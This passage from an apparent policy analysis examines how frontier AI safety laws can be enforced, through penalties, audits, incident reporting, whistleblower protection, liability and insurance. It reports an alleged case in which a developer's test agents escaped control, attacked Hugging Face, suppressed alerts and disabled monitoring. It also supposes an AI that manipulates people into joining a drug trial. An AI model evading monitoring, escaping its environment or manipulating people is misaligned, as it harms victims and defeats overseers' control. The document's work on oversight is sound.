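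If Congress passes a frontier law, it can make the federal duty a minimum or a maximum. A minimum would cover every state and let Illinois keep its audits. A maximum would give developers one rule, but if it required only disclosure, it would end the Illinois requirement that developers follow a published framework. Congress could keep the benefits of a single rule with less loss of safety by adopting the strictest workable state duties and overriding state laws only on the subjects that the federal law covers. States could then still act on dangers that Congress had left out.

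## Checking compliance and setting penalties

A developer that would lose money by obeying a safety rule will compare that loss with the cost of disobeying. The economist Gary Becker gave the comparison its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Breaking a rule doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > saving from not complying

For the example measure, the saving is the $35 million a year that the developer would lose on it.

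### How large the penalty must be

A $1 million fine for one violation can't deter this developer. Even if the regulator were certain to detect the violation, the developer would pay $1 million and keep $34 million of its $35 million gain. A fine of 3% of a $65 billion turnover, or $1.95 billion, would deter it if the chance of detection exceeded about 1.8% ($35 million / $1.95 billion).

Some of the maximum penalties in the main frontier laws are above this threshold and others are below it. In the table, a year without the measure counts as a single first violation.

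| Law | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Even 100% is not enough |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Even 100% is not enough |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Even 100% is not enough |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 1.8% |
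| EU AI Act, turnover of €500 million | €15 million | Even 100% is not enough |

The last row shows a weakness in the European rule. A 3% fine reaches $35 million only when turnover reaches about $1.2 billion, so a smaller developer with a dangerous model could still profit by disobeying. The larger figure is also uncertain, because Anthropic's reported $65 billion was an annualized rate in mid-2026, while the EU calculates its limit from the previous financial year's turnover. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If developers expected to pay a tenth of it, the chance of detection needed to deter them would rise to 18%.

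The state penalties are better suited to cheaper duties. Suppose a developer could save $200,000 by not publishing a required document. A $1 million fine outweighs that saving if the chance of detection is above 20%, and a missing public document is easy to detect. New York's legislature originally voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A $10 million fine would still have been too small to make a developer adopt the example measure, though two violations in a year could have cost $40 million.

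### Repeated violations, court orders, bans and reputation

How a court counts violations can matter more than the amount of each fine. Under the Illinois scale, a developer would have to commit 13 violations in its first year before its fines exceeded $35 million. If a court treated every day without a promised filter as a new violation, a limit of $1 million per violation would allow fines of up to $365 million in a year. The chance of detection needed to deter the developer would then be just under 10%.

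A violation can also continue for years before anyone notices. If the chance of detection is 10% each year, discovery takes ten years on average, and by then the developer has saved $350 million. A single fine on discovery would have to exceed that amount. A fine based only on the latest year's saving would leave the developer with most of the gain.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. By itself it deters little, because a developer that ignores the rule until a court intervenes keeps the money it has already saved. An injunction does make later violations riskier, since the court can impose further penalties for disobedience and the other side is now watching. A court might also make the developer surrender its past savings, but that still isn't enough when detection is uncertain. A developer that saves $35 million by violating the rule and has to return it half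 the time keeps an average of $17.5 million.

A market ban costs a large developer far more. A developer with revenue of $5.4 billion a month, half of it profit, would lose $2.7 billion in profit from a month's suspension. A 1.3% chance of that would outweigh the $35 million saving. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But a ban also hurts the hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, so developers may doubt that officials would impose one over a missing precaution. The railroads' experience with positive train control suggests that such doubts can be justified.

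Bad publicity could deter violations as much as a fine. If news of a violation cut the same developer's yearly revenue by 1%, or $650 million, it would lose perhaps $325 million in profit. About an 11% chance of discovery would then be enough to deter the violation, even without a fine. But the customers in the example value the measure at only $5 million a year, so it is unclear why they would leave if it were missing. They would have more reason to leave if the violation showed that the developer had lied about something that also affects them, such as the security of their data.

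### Enforcement by December 2026

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws enforceable in 2026, because New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. California's largest case nevertheless relies on older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the attack fell outside SB 53 and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake.

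The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, did not follow its own policies, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A court has not yet tested these claims. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

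Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty for 80 would be $200,000. A penalty of $35 million would require 14,000 violations. That is conceivable, because the state says OpenAI misled the public about safety, and California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled.

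The other remedies will probably matter more to OpenAI. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the state wins, the court will require the kind of precaution that SB 53 leaves to the developer, but only for OpenAI and at least four months after the attack.

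Europe's AI Office requested information in August, and the European Commission can fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers. California had more trouble getting information. Its Department of Justice served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Whichever account is right, an attorney general who has to begin with subpoenas after an attack will detect fewer violations than an inspector who already has access.

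### An audit, step by step

An audit can raise the chance of detecting violations before any harm occurs, but how much depends on how the audit is set up. Among the state laws, Illinois has the clearest requirement. The National Law Review reports that its yearly audits will begin in 2028.

**Choosing and paying the auditor.** In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, who must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The developer also pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that these conditions don't remove.

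The audit that requires the least access relies on documents and interviews. With more access, an auditor could query the model as a customer would, query it with the filters off, or inspect records of what AI agents did inside the company. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate compliance.

OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under constant oversight, according to the complaint. NPR reports that after the attack the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An auditor who read only the written policy could have missed this problem, but comparing the policy with the monitoring records might have revealed it. Even the records may be incomplete. The Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress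 alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor therefore also has to test whether the monitoring can be switched off.

Illinois auditors must judge whether a developer substantially complies with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls. Since the Act requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, the auditor can check that a promised filter was running throughout the year. A developer could pass this check with a filter that doesn't work, since finding that out requires specialists to attack it.

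Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Redaction keeps attackers from learning about weak points that the developer hasn't repaired. It can also hide embarrassing findings, and a regulator that sees only the redacted version can't tell whether a passage was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment.

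Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and can seek a penalty if the developer broke its framework or never obtained an audit. The $1 million limit on the penalty for a first violation also affects how thorough audits will be. If a serious audit cost $5 million, including staff time, a developer that cared only about profit would rather pay the fine or look for a cheaper auditor.

### Registration, designation and compulsory audits in California

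California regulated AI auditors before it required any audits. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. The text of SB 813 states that it does not require any developer to hire an auditor to do business in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). People often mistake the two laws for a duty to undergo an audit, as in the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

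| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Position in California |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (AB 1405) | Anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI rules | Compulsory for auditors from 2029 |
| State designation (SB 813) | Auditors who apply for the higher status | Voluntary |
| Compulsory audit | Developers | Proposed in November 2026, not law |

Registration is mostly a check on the auditor's honesty. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company. The audit report must describe the deficiencies, the remedies and the limits of the audit, and must say whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to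 the attorney general.

To be designated an "independent verification organization", an auditor must apply and show skill in assessing AI risks. It may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. The state can suspend or end the designation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work. A developer has some reason to hire such an auditor voluntarily because the audit may help it in a later lawsuit.

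The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought the preparations forward, gives 1 December 2027 as the final date for opening the register. The order also asked officials and outside experts to study four changes to the law:

- designated auditors would work on site at every large developer and conduct periodic audits;
- they would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
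- every frontier model would have a "kill switch", and auditors would check regularly that it worked;
- developers would have to report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model.

The resulting recommendations, which the governor released on 18 November, go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, auditors would need a license that the state could revoke. Auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, which would fix one weakness of the Illinois arrangement.

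UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal to let officials order an immediate shutdown if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Because this is an emergency power rather than a penalty, it would do little to deter a developer from quietly omitting a precaution. None of the recommendations has legal force, and the legislature could not consider bills based on them until it returned on 7 December.

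### When the audited company pays

The fee gives an auditor a reason to overlook problems, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value and will lose any client whose violation it reports. If it hides one violation, it keeps that client, but there is a chance q that the state will find out and revoke its license, which would cost it all n clients. The auditor earns more by lying if

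q < 1/n

A 10% chance of being caught is enough to keep an auditor with ten clients honest, but the chance has to be 50% for an auditor with two. Frontier AI has few developers to audit, so the state may have to recheck a large share of the auditors' work. An auditor that also works in other industries has more to lose, as long as being caught would drive away those clients too.

According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous, who works at the auditor METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

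The best evidence on how to reduce the pressure comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

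1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so factories could not choose.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to measure a random fifth of the readings again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much pollution typically varied between factories.

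Incompetence can't explain the false readings, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. It is harder to tell from the experiment which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together.

The Gujarat result points to a weakness in California's SB 813, which forbids fees that depend on the audit's result but still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. A factory in Gujarat could put pressure on its auditor without such a fee, because it could hire someone else the next year. California's experts suggested that the legislature consider having the state assign auditors, as Gujarat's new system did. The state could copy two other parts of that system by collecting a fee from every large developer and paying a separate team to repeat some of the tests.

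Other parts of the experiment are harder to transfer to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again with the same instrument and compare the result with the auditor's. Two competent teams testing an AI model for hacking ability may get different results because one thought of a better method, so a disagreement is weaker evidence of dishonesty. Paying auditors for accuracy is also difficult when nobody knows the true answer. Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and frontier AI may have only a handful.

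Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, so an honest report had consequences. If an honest AI audit can lead to a fine of at most $1 million, the developer in the example will still decline the measure.

### Incident reports

An audit samples the year's events, while a duty to report incidents covers events that no auditor saw. Reports are useful only if the law defines an incident broadly enough. Illinois's definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and deceptive behavior by a model that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the first category would not cover it, and a developer could dispute whether the second does. Because of this gap, the governor's order called for a definition that covers the recent incidents.

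The deadline for reporting an incident matters because other companies may have the same weakness. California's experts would shorten the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A short deadline works best if the developer can send a brief first notice and add the details later, since it may take weeks to work out what an agent did.

Developers also need a reason to report. If reporting would cost a developer $20 million in lost contracts and legal fees, a $1 million fine for not reporting won't persuade it to, even if it is certain to be caught. OpenAI's admission about losing control of its agents became a central allegation in the state's lawsuit. The state was entitled to use the admission, but other developers may now be more reluctant to report for fear of similar legal costs.

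Since 1976, American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots and others send confidential safety reports to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. A frontier law could similarly reduce the fine for a violation that the developer reports promptly and increase it for one that the developer hides. It should not waive the fine entirely, because a developer could then skip the example measure every year and avoid the fine by reporting the violation.

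### Employees who report violations

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has switched off a safeguard on a model it uses internally. If 100 employees know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 63%, but if only five know, it is about 5%. Even a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter the developer if it faced the $1.95 billion fine, but a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

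Illinois forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of the Act, or conduct that creates a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic AI risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell employees about their rights. An internal channel helps managers who want to fix a problem, but a report that stays inside the company doesn't make the regulator more likely to find out.

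California's experts want to extend the state's existing whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Contractors do some of the testing, and a company can end their work without firing anyone. Former employees may fear a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality. The state accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

Protection from dismissal doesn't compensate an employee who reports a violation and then can't get hired by any other AI company. In finance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission addresses this problem by paying informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, an informant would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, which is probably too little for a well-paid engineer who risks a career. Small fines therefore also make rewards less effective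 at raising the chance of detection.

### When a check becomes a formality

A company can satisfy every formal requirement of an audit without the audit finding anything useful. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the American drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had examined the paperwork for the inventory but had not visited the warehouses, because standard practice at the time did not require it. A review that examined an AI developer's written policies but never a running model would have the same defect.

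A regulator can look for several warning signs:

- results cluster just inside a limit, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did;
- the same deficiency appears year after year without a remedy;
- auditors finish in a few days and charge too little to have tested anything;
- serious incidents occur in areas that the last audit approved or left out.

A run of clean reports is weaker evidence of a careless auditor when there are few developers, because the reports accumulate more slowly. Suppose an honest auditor would find a serious problem in one audit out of five. That auditor would still produce ten clean reports in a row about 11% of the time, and 20 in a row about 1% of the time. With five large developers, each audited once a year, 20 audits take four years. Repeating a few tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did, would reveal a careless auditor much sooner.

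Industry critics object that the states have created audit rules before anyone has agreed on standards for the audits. The objection has some merit for SB 813, because each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Two auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The states might also reward companies for buying a certificate that has little connection with safety. Europe's technical standards have been late, which suggests that agreement could take years.

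Many of an auditor's questions are matters of fact that don't depend on an agreed standard, such as whether a developer ran the filter it promised, kept its agents off the internet during tests and reported its incidents. Standards also tend to develop through practice. In 1933, American law began requiring independent audits of companies that sold securities to the public, but accountants didn't make observing inventories standard practice until 1939, after the McKesson & Robbins scandal.

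The objection is strongest when an auditor has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, since auditors have no accepted way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. A state can avoid most of this difficulty by starting with audits of facts, as Illinois has largely done, and adding judgments about risk as test methods improve. California's experts propose that the state set the baseline standards itself, with reference to national and international ones. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient standard, but the state would need staff who could keep the standards up to date.

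## Using liability and insurance

A court can make a developer pay for harm even if no statute required the precaution it should have taken, whereas a regulator can fine a developer only for breaking a written duty. How much liability improves safety depends on what the victim has to prove and how much money the developer has.

### Three rules on when a developer must pay

Under **negligence**, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under **strict liability**, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as people who blast with dynamite generally do in the United States. **Product liability** covers companies that sell defective products. It is strict for manufacturing defects, but for design defects courts often ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to a negligence test.

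Under negligence, a developer has reason to take the precautions it expects a court to require, but little reason to go further. Under strict liability, the developer weighs the cost of every precaution against the damages it would otherwise owe, and may withhold a model that remains dangerous even with all of them. Product liability encourages the developer to focus on the models it sells rather than those it only uses internally.

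Most legal scholars who write about AI favor strict or product liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence, mainly because AI produces benefits that the developer can't charge for. Suppose answering a question about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $10 to the average user, earns the developer $1, and causes $3 of expected harm because a few people use the answer to hurt themselves. Society gains $7 from each answer. Under strict liability, the developer loses $2 on each answer, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if a court would consider the answer reasonable, so it lets the model answer.

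Supporters of strict liability reply that the government could subsidize AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't change this decision, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. The subsidy would have to pay at least $2 for this kind of answer, and no agency could set a price for every kind.

That argument is much weaker for a request to design a pathogen, where refusing deprives the public of very little. A legislature could therefore apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary is hard to draw, since the ability to find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and the people who fix them. American courts also consider how common an activity is, so they might stop treating such abilities as abnormal once many developers' models have them.

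Product liability applies only when there is a sale or some other commercial distribution. It would not cover the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during a test, before any sale, nor would it cover theft of a model's weights or some free releases. Negligence can cover all of these. In 2008, for example, Florida's highest court held that an organization storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people.

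Negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss or emotional distress, so if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to AI agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

The rules also differ in how well they work when a developer is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) finds in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a party may take too few precautions and may take up an activity that isn't worth its risk.

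In the model, a party with assets y spends x on care, and the chance of an accident is p(x). Under strict liability, a party that cares only about expected cost minimizes

x + p(x) × y

Under negligence, the party can instead spend x*, the amount of care the court requires, and owe nothing if an accident happens anyway. It will do so if x* is less than the lowest total of care spending and expected liability it could reach by taking less care. As a party's assets grow, its care therefore rises gradually under strict liability, but under negligence it jumps to the required level while the assets are still smaller than the harm.

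Under strict liability, the example measure saves the developer half of its expected damages, because it halves the chance of disaster. Under negligence, the measure saves the developer all of its expected damages if a court would accept it as reasonable care. The gains below include the $5 million from customers.

| Rule | Chance of having to pay | Developer's yearly gain from the measure | Reachable funds needed for the gain to equal the $50M cost |
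|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 50% | $15 million | $90 billion |
| Strict liability | 100% | $25 million | $45 billion |
| Negligence | 50% | $25 million | $45 billion |
| Negligence | 100% | $45 million | $22.5 billion |

Negligence needs half as much money behind it, but a developer with $20 billion would decline the measure under either rule.

Ramakrishnan also uses insolvency as an argument for negligence. In one example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A $10 million safety program cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, a $50 million program cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million program cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the $10 million program, for a total of $60 million in spending and expected damages. If courts required the $50 million program under a negligence rule, the developer would buy it, since $50 million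 is less than $60 million.

Ramakrishnan expects negligence liability to encourage the $200 million program too, if courts' idea of reasonable care keeps pace with the reduction in risk, but by Shavell's reasoning it wouldn't. A developer guided only by money would buy the $10 million program, accept being found negligent and end up $140 million better off than with the $200 million program. Yet moving from the $50 million program to the $200 million one would prevent $800 million of expected harm. A stricter standard of care can therefore reduce safety when a developer has few assets.

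### Proving that the developer was careless

The higher gains under negligence depend on the assumption that victims can prove their case. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that they can, because courts ask narrow questions. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. A court might similarly ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, a developer could follow every accepted practice and still release something very dangerous. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm caused by that remaining danger.

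Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes treat the decision to sell as negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In the AI cases that Ramakrishnan examined, developers said that they had taken reasonable precautions. None had argued that its model's misconduct was impossible to predict or prevent, which suggests that their lawyers expected that argument to fail. But these cases concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, and a jury might be more forgiving about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

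Causation is a harder problem. The victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the model did. In the example, the measure would prevent only half of the disasters, so a victim who had to prove that it would more likely than not have prevented this one would narrowly fail. Even if courts could identify the preventable disasters and charged the developer only for those, the measure would save the developer $20 million a year instead of $40 million, no more than under strict liability.

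American courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, that is enough to find that the negligence caused it. Negligence has the advantage shown in the table only if courts are equally generous to victims of AI.

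Victims may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work for the developers or rely on them for access to models. The proposed solution is a malfunction doctrine, which would let the jury infer negligence without further proof if a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as by urging a user to commit suicide. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Either version would help someone harmed by a chatbot's bad behavior more than someone harmed by a criminal whose model did exactly what he asked.

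### Why liability can discourage testing

A developer that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger. A plaintiff can use that evidence to show what caused the harm, or to ask for **punitive damages**, an additional sum that punishes especially bad conduct.

Suppose the developer in the example has never tested for the danger that the measure addresses. Its expected damages are 0.2% × 50% × $20 billion = $20 million a year. A test would confirm the danger, and the record of it would raise the chance that the developer has to pay from 50% to 80%, increasing expected damages to $32 million a year. Under either rule, the measure would still cost the developer more than it saved, so the test would make the developer $12 million a year worse off without making anyone safer. A developer that cared only about profit would skip the test.

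Under negligence, a developer has a reason to test if the remedy is cheap. If the measure cost $10 million a year and a court accepted it as reasonable care, the developer could test, take the measure and owe no damages. Its net cost would be $5 million a year after the $5 million from customers, compared with $20 million in expected damages if it did not test. Liability thus encourages developers to look for problems they can afford to fix and to avoid looking for the others.

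Strict liability can also favor publishing a model's weights, which is a more dangerous kind of release. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers has records of what users did with it, and the victim of a cyberattack can use those records in court. If the developer publishes the weights, there may be no records. Under negligence, a court might at least decide that publishing the weights was careless. Strict liability doesn't offset the lack of records in this way, which is one reason Ramakrishnan doesn't consider it a solution.

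The incentives become even worse after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan suggests laws under which courts could award extra damages if a developer failed to investigate or disclose harm, or had no independent evaluators. Directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. A director's fortune would cover very little of a $100 billion loss, but the fear of losing it might influence decisions more than the prospect of the company's bankruptcy.

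Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that no liability rule can fully correct these incentives, and that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that it might be too early for detailed rules, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but writes in the newer article that they are now emerging.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

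Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a harm large enough to bankrupt the developer, and proposes charging developers for the risk of disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A system that would do that might have done something much worse, so the court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger danger.

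To see how large they would have to be, suppose that the example measure also cuts the yearly chance of a related $20 million accident by 10 percentage points. Under strict liability with certain payment, the developer gains $25 million from the measure. Avoiding compensation for the smaller accidents adds 10% × $20 million = $2 million. The remaining gap is $23 million, so the punitive damages for each accident must be

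$23 million / 10% = $230 million

That is 11.5 times the compensation. If the developer had only a 50% chance of having to pay for either kind of harm, the figure would be $680 million, or 34 times the compensation.

American courts would probably reject both amounts. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit may be much lower when the compensation is already substantial. Even if the award were nine times the compensation, the developer would gain $45 million a year from the measure and still decline it.

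The Court has sometimes allowed more. In 1993 it upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most victims of a $100 billion disaster would be outside it. A legislature might avoid this obstacle by imposing a fine, payable to the state, after a near miss.

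The proposal also depends on how many small accidents serve as warnings for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, while 10 warnings would probably be too few. The example assumes 100. Someone must also estimate how close each accident came to a catastrophe, and no court has a reliable method for that. The developer also has a reason to prevent the small accidents in the cheapest way, which may remove the warnings without reducing the larger danger.

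### Making developers pay for each other

Friedman proposes **shared residual liability**, under which other developers would pay whatever the responsible one could not. American states use a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When one fails, its competitors help pay its claims.

Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example, each with $20 billion and a 50% chance of having to pay. Together they could cover the $100 billion harm. If one of them takes the measure, it saves $10 million a year in expected damages, as before, because its own disaster would still cost it all $20 billion. But the other four also save $10 million each. With the $5 million from customers, the industry gains $55 million from a measure that costs $50 million.

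The other four could therefore pay the first developer the $35 million it would otherwise lose, and keep $5 million between them. Alternatively, all five could agree to take the measure, and each would gain $5 million. But each would gain another $35 million by secretly breaking the agreement while the rest kept it, so the developers would have to check on one another. The agreement would be worthless if checking cost each more than $5 million a year.

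Friedman expects developers to respond in roughly this way, by sharing safety tools and agreeing on outside audits. The law might need to exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. Developers could also form a **mutual**, an insurer that its customers own, as many large American law firms have done.

A developer's share of the bill would depend on how risky it is, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These all measure the developer's size, so two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if only one had taken the example measure. The formula would work better if it also included audit results.

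A developer might be less careful if others would pay part of the bill. To limit this, Friedman would normally have the responsible developer use up its own funds first. But if its bankruptcy would put its technology in less careful hands, it might be sensible for the others to pay earlier and treat the money as a loan.

Another difficulty in the example is that a single disaster would bankrupt all five developers. A government might rescue the industry to avoid that, and developers that expected a rescue would worry less about paying damages. Friedman acknowledges that the arrangement also does nothing if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

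### When insurance makes developers safer

A developer that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to buy full insurance against one. In the example, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be 0.2% × 50% × $100 billion = $100 million a year, but an uninsured developer expects to pay only $20 million a year. Four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that now fall on victims. In Shavell's model, a party that cares only about expected cost never buys insurance against a harm greater than its assets, so a government that wants developers to hold such cover has to require it.

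The effect of that requirement depends on what the insurer can see:

- If the insurer can verify the measure, it can halve the premium to $50 million. The developer then gains $55 million from a measure that costs $50 million, and adopts it.
- If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the measure, the premium is the same either way. The developer gains only the $5 million from customers, less than the $15 million it would have gained without insurance.

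Shavell finds more generally that compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe that care, and to no care at all if they can't. An insurer can easily check whether a power company has installed a safety device, but it may not know how well the company trains its operators. Similarly, it would be easier for an AI insurer to confirm that a filter was running than to judge whether staff took warnings seriously.

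*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance makes the public safer only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the loss of care that coverage causes. Insured companies have less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for accidents. Insurers try to counteract this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, setting conditions and refusing claims from those who break them. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation.

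Insurers sometimes fail. They have set prices too low to win customers, and some have helped customers avoid liability through formal checklists or by hiding information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that strike people outside the market, because customers already press companies to prevent accidents that would harm the customers themselves. Frontier AI poses this kind of risk. Its developers also have overconfident founders and are racing for market share, both of which an insurer might restrain.

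Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for a few major developers, limited to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. The law would encourage a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it insures. It would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer it solely owned, since the developer would then still bear the loss. A single insurer wouldn't have to cut prices to compete and could spread the cost of studying AI risk over the whole industry. However, the developers who own a mutual would also be the ones it inspects, so they might agree to go easy on one another. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

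The insurer must also be able to pay. If it collected $50 million a year from each of five developers, it would need 400 years to accumulate $100 billion. Without much larger reserves, or backing from other insurers or a government, the insurer would, like the developer, treat a $100 billion loss as no worse than its own bankruptcy, and so would have too little reason to inspect its customers carefully.

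### The nuclear model and today's AI policies

American nuclear plant operators pool funds to cover accidents that one operator may be unable to pay for alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each operator to buy private insurance, which has been set at $500 million per site since January 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16.3 billion. The Act limits liability to that total and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

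Copying this for AI would be difficult because there are so few developers. With the same private insurance, five developers would each have to contribute up to about $3.2 billion to reach a total of $16.3 billion, or $19.9 billion to reach $100 billion.

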